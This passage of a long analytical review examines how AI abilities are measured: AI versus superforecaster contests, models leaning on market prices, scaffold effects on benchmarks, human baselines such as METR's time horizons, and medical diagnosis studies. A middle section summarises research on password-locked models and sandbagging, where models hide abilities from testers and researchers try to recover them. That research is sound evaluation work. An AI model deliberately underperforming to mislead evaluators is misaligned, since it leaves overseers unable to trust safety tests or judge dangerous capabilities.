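| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
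| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

(The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

This design is better than ForecastBench's because both sides forecast the same events at nearly the same time. Nobody has to estimate how hard the 2024 questions were compared with the 2026 ones, or hide later news from the bots. It also addresses much of Good Judgment's objection, since the human forecasts were new and the Pros could talk to each other. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had led every contest by a large margin. That fairly described most of the earlier results, but not the spring results, which Metaculus published in September.

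The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is hard to attribute to chance, because the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Whether the Pros are still slightly ahead is a different question, and 99 questions are far too few to answer it. The spring interval implies that the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points from one question to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points at the usual 5% level, a contest would need about

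(1.96 + 0.84)² × (18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions

or nearly 17 times as many as in spring. If the true gap was the same in both 2026 contests, combining them gives about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. Any remaining lead for the Pros is therefore probably small, but the bots could also be slightly ahead.

The spring questions all resolved within a few months, so they can't show who is better at predicting events several years away. The bots did better than the Pros on questions about quantities (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), so a different mix of questions might have changed the winner, although each group is small. Ten Pros with three days per question aren't necessarily the best people can do, just as a bot with an hour and a half isn't the best AI can do.

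People look better when forecasters are compared individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer. But the Pros could read each other's forecasts before finalizing their own, so each Pro's score reflects some help from the team, while the bots got no help from one another. A fairer test would hide the Pros' forecasts from each other or let the bots share theirs.

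Choosing the bots carefully matters at least as much as pooling them. The best bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. But in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Most of the 274 were weaker, and a median counts weak and strong bots equally. The gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench shows that human crowds have the same problem.

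Metaculus also runs a public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots enter individually. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took this as a sign that human and AI forecasters were tied. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, which gives him inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome. The Cup has only about fifty questions per season, so its top places depend a lot on luck.

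### When forecasters can see the market's price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, models can receive the market's price along with each market question. The price is about ten days old by the deadline, but it still summarizes what many informed people believe. A model that repeats that price will get a good score without any forecasting skill.

GPT-4.5 came close to doing that. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was shown. That alone wouldn't prove copying, because good forecasters who work separately also tend to agree. But GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market's.

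The superforecasters had the prices too. Dominus found prices on all 90 market questions in the human set, and some superforecasters referred to them in their written reasons. So the prices don't explain why AI caught up. They do change what the score measures, and the interesting question becomes how much each forecaster improves on the price.

In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 forecasters on the leaderboard with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few forecasters would seem to beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing significantly better. Each does so when tested on its own, without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two separately because others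 had already singled them out.

That test was slightly too hard. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price forecasters were given, but the scoring rule uses the price on the deadline, which nobody had when the questions came out. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one, so a few of the 442 might match or beat the price they were given. Even so, about three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than someone who copied the older price.

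The same is true of the plain models that ForecastBench runs itself. The institute converts market scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 points and perfect forecasts score 100. These models typically scored 51.5 points without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the price, and their departures from it lowered their scores.

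Better systems do add something. Alur and colleagues tested models on ForecastBench's 76 market questions with and without search and the price:

| Brier score | Without the price | With the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with adaptive search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.074. Adaptive search scored 0.085 without the price, which was better than the price alone, and 0.075 with it. These are retrospective tests on few questions, but they show why a score has to be reported with its conditions. For a company that wants forecasts about its own products, where no market exists, the 0.085 is more relevant than the 0.075.

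Cassi's system instead makes a forecast first and compares it with the market price afterwards. If they differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. In January 2026 this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap that then remained between the system and the superforecasters.

Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices can't tell when the market is wrong. It cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut came. But a forecast of 92%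 would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained little by going to 100%, and they would have received the worst possible score if the cut hadn't come. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test includes too few to be strong evidence about who forecasts better.

Alur and colleagues then gave their system a harder test of 1,610 questions, asking for forecasts at five dates in each of 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The market scored 0.111, the AIA Forecaster 0.126 and o3 0.132. But a combination of the AIA Forecaster and the market did better than the market alone.

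It may seem odd that a worse forecaster can improve a better one. Let A and M be the average squared errors of the AI and the market, and let C be the average product of their errors. If the AI's forecast gets a weight w and the market's gets 1 − w, the combined forecast has an average squared error of

w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C

The combined score is lowest when w = (M − C) / (A + M − 2C), so giving the AI some weight helps whenever C is smaller than M. Here M is 0.1106 and A is 0.1258. If C were 0.100, meaning that the two make similar but not identical mistakes, the best weight for the AI would be about 29% and the combined score would be about 0.108.

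A system that copies the market price makes the same errors as the market, so C equals M and giving it any weight cannot improve on the market's forecast. On this test it would score 0.111 and rank above the AIA Forecaster, but an investor who already follows the market could learn something only from the AIA Forecaster.

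## How far do capability tests understate what AI systems can do?

Scaffolds improved AI forecasts without changing the underlying models, and their effects can be much larger in capability evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. On a set of mathematics problems, Astra solved fewer problems with one scaffold than it did by itself. So readers can't add a standard amount to a published score to find out what a model can do.

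### Raising a score without building a new model

An early attempt to measure these effects came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Benchmarks use different scales, so they converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. For example, developers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20.

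| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt wording: "think step by step" | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
| Scaffold: copies of a model share out a task | More than 10 on programming | About 80 times |
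| Attempts: a second model picks the best of 100 | More than 26 on mathematics | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes.

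Some of the gains have shrunk since 2023. Asking a model to think step by step helped because the model could build on the intermediate results it wrote down. Newer models do this without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that the instruction helped these models little and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Worked examples show a model what form and standard of answer is expected, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that they consistently lowered the scores of its reasoning model R1.

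Tools supply what a model lacks, such as recent news or reliable arithmetic. In Alur and colleagues' forecasting tests, adaptive search cut a model's Brier score by about a quarter. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training, either on a small set of examples or with a reward for good answers. It cut the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model by about a tenth.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, show the effects of scaffolds and longer reasoning most clearly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. Between requests, the Standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations.

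| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332, so extra spending can't explain the improvement. With the Standard scaffold, Astra presumably had to work out again anything it hadn't written down. More reasoning helped a lot with that scaffold, at least from low effort upwards, but made almost no difference with the adapter because there was little left to gain.

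ARC Prize now reports both results. It keeps the Standard scaffold because the scaffold works the same way for every company's models, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions. That makes sense for ranking models, but the adapter's result is the better guide to what Astra can do.

Testers benefit from more attempts only if they can pick out the right answer. In mathematics, the program Lean can do this by checking every step of a proof written in its formal language. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an elaborate agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that just alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean resolved the same nine, so the elaborate design added no ability on those problems, though it did reduce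 the cost of resolving the hardest ones.

### Ten research problems in mathematics

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its first round, in February 2026, participants ran their own systems. According to Harvard FAS, it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much mathematicians had guided it. Since then, the organizers have run the tests themselves and allowed no human help once a system has started.

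In October 2026, they gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions, and a score of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 counted as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used:

| System | Models | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | Astra, Astra Pro, two Claude models, one Gemini model | 9 |
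| MerLean | Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil, a scaffold from an academic team, cost $1,888. The scores for each problem in Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, show that ProofCouncil's two-problem lead came from solving three problems that Astra alone didn't and missing one that Astra solved. If two equally good systems differ on four problems, a split at least as uneven as three to one will occur 62.5% of the time. So this test doesn't show that ProofCouncil is better in general.

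ProofCouncil had a scaffold, about 52 times the budget and additional models. Elicitation includes giving a judge more computation to bring out what it can do, but not adding other models, which are different judges. First Proof didn't test Astra Pro by itself, so part of ProofCouncil's gain may come from using a better model.

ProofCouncil may not have needed the Claude and Gemini models. Jiang and colleagues ran their own scaffold, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, using Astra to write the proofs, check them and advise on strategy. Astra had no web search in this run, although both it and ProofCouncil had it in First Proof's test. Ansatz recorded solutions to the same nine problems as ProofCouncil, one of them only after the researchers lifted the time limit.

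However, no expert has graded those nine solutions, and model reviewers can be too lenient. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, proof-writing agents approved 206 of their own results, but a fresh copy of a model rejected 20 of them. Claude agents also coordinated Ansatz's work on an earlier set of problems and may have done so again, so the experiment may not have used Astra alone.

A scaffold can also hide ability. MerLean had Astra available and solved only four problems, three fewer than Astra did with a single prompt.

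The June 2026 round offers a cleaner comparison because First Proof tested the same model both alone and in a scaffold. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that GPT-5.5 Pro cost $117, while a scaffold built on it from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799. The scaffold cost 41 times as much, but both passed the same five problems.

METR would call some of the failures in that round spurious. ProofCouncil passed six problems, but a technical fault kept it from submitting an answer to a seventh, which the other two systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro solved almost flawlessly. A Princeton system passed only one problem, and its developers found that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

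Astra's 7 out of 10 probably understates what it can do with more computation, but these tests don't show by how much. Two more experiments with a budget of $1,888 would help. In the first, Astra would make many independent attempts at each problem and choose its best answer. The budget would pay for about 52 runs of all ten problems. In the second, ProofCouncil would use Astra in every role. Comparing the two experiments would show what the scaffold adds, and comparing the second with the original ProofCouncil would show what the other models add.

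Some benchmarks fix the budget in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed five AI systems $300 for each of 68 open problems, and Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A fixed budget makes the systems easier to compare, but the score measures what Astra can do for $300 per problem, which may be less than it could do for $3,000.

### Finding a gap when nobody knows the true ability

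*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an ability that a model exhibits and one that it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. In a translation test, a reasonable prompt might ask the model to imitate a professional translator. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't reasonable, because it supplies much of the ability being tested.

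By this definition, showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried. Testers can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model completes a task once in every 1,000 attempts on average. Testers who make 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. Someone who makes 5,000 attempts and can recognize a success has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

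If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, or 3% after 100 failures. But this limit applies only to the prompt, tools and settings they used.

A score that keeps rising with effort suggests that a gap remains. Astra's score with the Standard scaffold was still rising between very high and maximum effort, and a better scaffold added a great deal. A score that has stopped rising is weaker evidence that no gap remains. Ansatz spent about nine hours on one of First Proof's October problems, longer than on any other, and didn't solve it. ProofCouncil also missed that problem, but Astra solved it with a single prompt. Someone who had seen only Ansatz's long search might have concluded that the problem was beyond Astra.

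### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers can get around the missing answer by hiding an ability in a model themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much each method recovered:

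share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20%, its score with the password is 60% and elicitation brings it to 50%, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability. (These numbers are invented.) In the experiments, recovery depended mainly on what the testers had to train the model with:

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
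| --- | --- |
| One good solution | Often most of the ability, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred correct answers | Most of the ability on multiple-choice questions |
| Good answers from one subject only | Usually as much as with answers from all subjects |
| Answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's ability, but often far less than the hidden ability |
| Only marks for the model's own attempts | Most of the ability in programming, but less in mathematics |

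Surprisingly, a single example could be enough. It can't have taught the model to program, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had. Training on one subject even unlocked others that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

The failures matter more for testing advanced models. Grading the model's own attempts helped only if some were right, because training needs a good answer to reward. The locked model rarely produced one in mathematics. Good examples work better, but nobody can write them for a task that no human expert can do. Training is therefore less reliable at revealing a model's hidden ability when that ability exceeds its testers' own.

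In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to reach by training the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Directly adjusting the model's internal activity failed even on the multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of locked model and describes a simpler method that recovers part of the hidden ability, in which testers write the beginning of the model's answer.

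These experiments show which methods can fail, but not how much tests understate what an ordinary model can do. The researchers deliberately trained the hidden abilities, which may have made them easier to bring out. Most of the models also learned to hide an ability only after their main training. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

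A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a model could respond differently to new elicitation methods than a merely confused model would. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that planted abilities were fairly easy to elicit from most earlier models, and trained a new model that resists more elicitation methods. Success with the older models is therefore weak evidence that testers could recover what a more capable model was withholding. But a low score alone is not evidence of sandbagging, since a model that lacks the ability would also score low.

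### When the user is the weak link

In ordinary use, much of the elicitation is up to the user. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and their median score was 76%. The median for the others was 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers entered the cases themselves, using a prompt they had prepared, GPT-4's median score was 92%.

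Researchers helped GPT-4 get this result, which people often describe as AI beating doctors on its own. They gave it the complete case and a carefully written prompt. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, and Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that only a fraction of them realized they could paste in the whole case. Some doctors also stuck to their own diagnosis when GPT-4 disagreed, which better prompts wouldn't have changed.

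*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap among people without medical training. Nearly 1,300 adults in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical problems and had to name a possible cause and decide what kind of care to seek. Given the full description, three AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources.

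The models' knowledge got lost at two points in the conversations. In roughly 30% of them, the models failed to mention a relevant condition because people left out details or the models misunderstood what they were told. More was lost afterwards, when people had to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions. A benchmark that gives the model the whole case can't detect either problem.

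The written cases also overstate how well the models would do with a real patient, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. A patient may not know that a stiff neck matters, and a good doctor would ask about it. The 92% and the 95% therefore depend on human work that the model might not be able to do.

Later trials suggest the gap can shrink. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a system that compared a doctor's diagnosis with the model's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors who used it scored 82% to 85%, against 75% for those with conventional resources and 90% for the model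 alone. These trials used different tasks and designs, so they don't show which change helped most.

### What safety frameworks and evaluators ask for

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. An understated score is especially risky here, because an attacker may spend more effort on elicitation than the company's testers did. Several companies have therefore put elicitation rules in their safety frameworks:

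- In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set out to measure the full ability that the relevant attacker could extract. Its testers were to use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, called for tests on models without safety training that might hide an ability. Testers also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. Six months of progress in elicitation methods was a reason to test a model again.
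- Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, to seek to give models appropriate scaffolds and other aids.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets a similar standard. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do and reduces the risk that a model deceives its testers. Evaluators give more practical guidance. METR tells testers to find and fix spurious failures, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to reserve a set of questions for the final score.

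The companies' rules and the EU code describe how hard testers should try, but they don't limit how far test results may understate a model's abilities, so a company can follow them and still miss an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with answers from an earlier Claude model. In their experiments, fine-tuning with a weaker model's answers often left much of the hidden ability unrecovered, so they think Anthropic's tests were less conclusive than they might seem.

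Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. Planted abilities could help a company decide how large the buffer should be. If its testers usually recover only half of an ability their colleagues hid, the company needs a larger buffer than if they recover nearly all of it. This would be a rough guide, because abilities that nobody planted may be harder to find.

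## Who are the people behind a claim of human-level performance?

When an AI company says its model has reached human level, it has compared the model with particular people, who had certain tools and a certain amount of time. Published claims often include little detail about these people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human baselines that found small samples of easily recruited people, people and models answering different questions, and results without uncertainty estimates.

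### Building a baseline from contractors

METR describes its human baseline in unusual detail. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, and it calls the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time the model's 50% time horizon. The name is misleading, because the horizon refers to the human expert's working time, not the model's. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

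To get the human times, METR hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners. Their working conditions appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Almost every decision about them makes the human times longer or shorter, and the AI's horizon changes with them:

| Decision | METR's usual choice | Likely effect on the AI's horizon |
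| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is recruited | Professionals with about 5 years' relevant experience, most from leading universities | Shorter than with average professionals |
| Pay | Extra for speed or success | Shorter, if the bonus works |
| Time limit | Eight hours | Unclear, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times |
| Tools | The web, but no AI assistants | Longer than if people could use AI |
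| Knowledge of the setting | Little or none | Longer |
| Failed attempts | Left out of the average | Shorter |

METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying n times together and taking the nth root. Suppose four people try a task. Three finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up. METR would count the task as (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours long. If the fourth person would have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four would have been (2 × 4 × 8 × 16)^(1/4), or about 5.7 hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes AI look worse than it should.

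People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for finding the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. METR has given little weight to its data on human reliability because its baseliners had too little incentive to complete long tasks.

In a made-up example, a model's odds of success on a task of t hours are (4/t)^0.6 and people's are (2/t)^0.5. The model succeeds half the time on 4-hour tasks, and people succeed half the time on 2-hour tasks. The model is more reliable on tasks of up to 128 hours, where both succeed 11% of the time. Now suppose better pay persuades people to keep going, and their odds become (4/t)^0.4. The model is then more reliable only up to 4 hours, although the model itself hasn't changed. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, they can cross at an absurdly long task length.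 This is probably the source of the horizon of more than 800,000 years in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*.

### What a slower baseline does to the AI's score

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose METR had hired people who were c times slower on every task. Every t would become ct, but the model would still succeed and fail on the same tasks. The curve would fit equally well if h became ch, because (ct)/(ch) = t/h. So if the people took twice as long, the model's horizon would double.

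Real baselines can differ by much more than a factor of two. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), warns that baseliners know much less about the setting than ordinary employees do. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time is 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time.

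The contractors are still the right baseline for measuring what an AI can do as a newcomer, because the AI agents hadn't seen the code before either. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Reading it as two hours of an experienced employee's work would be a mistake.

If baseliners are slower by the same factor on every task, every model's horizon is multiplied by the same number, so the growth trend doesn't change. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

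The trend could still be wrong if the baseliners' speed depends on the length of the task, for example because METR gives its hardest tasks to its best people. If the measured time equals the true time raised to the power 0.9, an eightfold increase in a model's true horizon would appear as only a 6.5-fold increase (8^0.9). ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### From minutes to a working week

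In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows four of them, along with a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, who works at METR:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
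| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

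At that rate, the difference between contractors' and maintainers' times equals about 8 to 15 months of progress, since a factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2. If the ratio also holds for long tasks, which nobody has shown, a 40-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 2 to 8 hours in maintainers' time, and models would reach 40 hours of maintainers' time in 2027 or early 2028.

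In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Horizons also depend on which tasks are selected. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the January tasks.

An hour of human time also doesn't always represent the same step in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) reported in a March note that its results depend more on the choice of statistical model as AI models complete more of the tasks.

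METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But they rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline acceptable, whereas models a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

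In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the estimates are extrapolations. Different human baselines might also explain much of the gap. If OpenAI's figure is based on how long the work takes employees who know it well, the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 would account for most of the 33-fold difference. That would leave a factor of about 2 to 7, which messier tasks could explain.

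### When the time limit picks the winner

An older METR experiment, RE-Bench (2024), shows how much the comparison between people and AI agents depends on the time limit. It tested both on seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training program run faster. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, who could use AI tools.

With two hours, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. (The 32-hour scores are the best of several attempts, and no one worked for 32 hours straight.) The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from additional time.

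Those agents are long out of date, and an eight-hour limit would no longer favor the experts as it did then. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was already above eight hours in early 2026.

METR has since tried a different kind of baseline, in which everyone uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a training program, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a pilot on a single task, and it doesn't show how either group would compare with people working without AI. But as AI tools become standard, a person who uses a slightly older model may be a more informative baseline than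 a person without AI.

### Doctors without their books

In June 2025, Microsoft reported that an AI system had diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. The paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori and colleagues, used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors and the AI system started each case with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, and another AI model supplied the findings. They had to decide what to look for, unlike in the tests with complete written cases.

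| Judge | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 doctors from the US and UK | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's scaffold | 80% | $2,396 |
| The same scaffold, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but Microsoft didn't let them use search engines, textbooks or AI models, or ask colleagues for help. Microsoft said this was because the cases are published, so a doctor could have found the answer online, and because the researchers wanted to measure what doctors can do unaided.

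The ban went much further than preventing doctors from finding the answer, which would have been reasonable. It also probably hurt the doctors' performance more than it would have hurt the AI's, since the AI was trained on a great deal of medical literature. A doctor who can't remember the signs of a rare disease would normally look them up.

Critics also objected to the choice of doctors, who were all generalists. The journal selects cases that are hard even for specialists, and a family doctor who suspected a rare blood disease would refer the patient to a hematologist. Microsoft answers that no single doctor has the breadth to cover all of these cases, which is true but is a reason to compare the AI with a team of specialists. None of the cases involved a healthy person with a harmless complaint, so the study can't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm in an ordinary clinic.

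Nobody seems to have repeated Microsoft's test with doctors who had their usual resources. A Google study published a few months earlier gives some idea of how much these might help. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors complete cases from the same journal series and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Doctors without help included the correct diagnosis in about 34% of cases, and doctors who could search for information did so in 44%. Google's model, working alone, included it in 59%. Search therefore reduced the model's lead from about 25 percentage points to 15. The doctors in the trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues could also use their normal sources, and they still scored below the AI on written cases.

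So the AI would probably have beaten Microsoft's doctors even if they had been allowed their books, but "four times as accurate" compares it with generalists under exam conditions. The table also shows that o3 was almost as accurate without the scaffold as with it. On its economical setting, the scaffold's main benefit was cutting the cost by about 70%.

### Measuring models against an employee's standard

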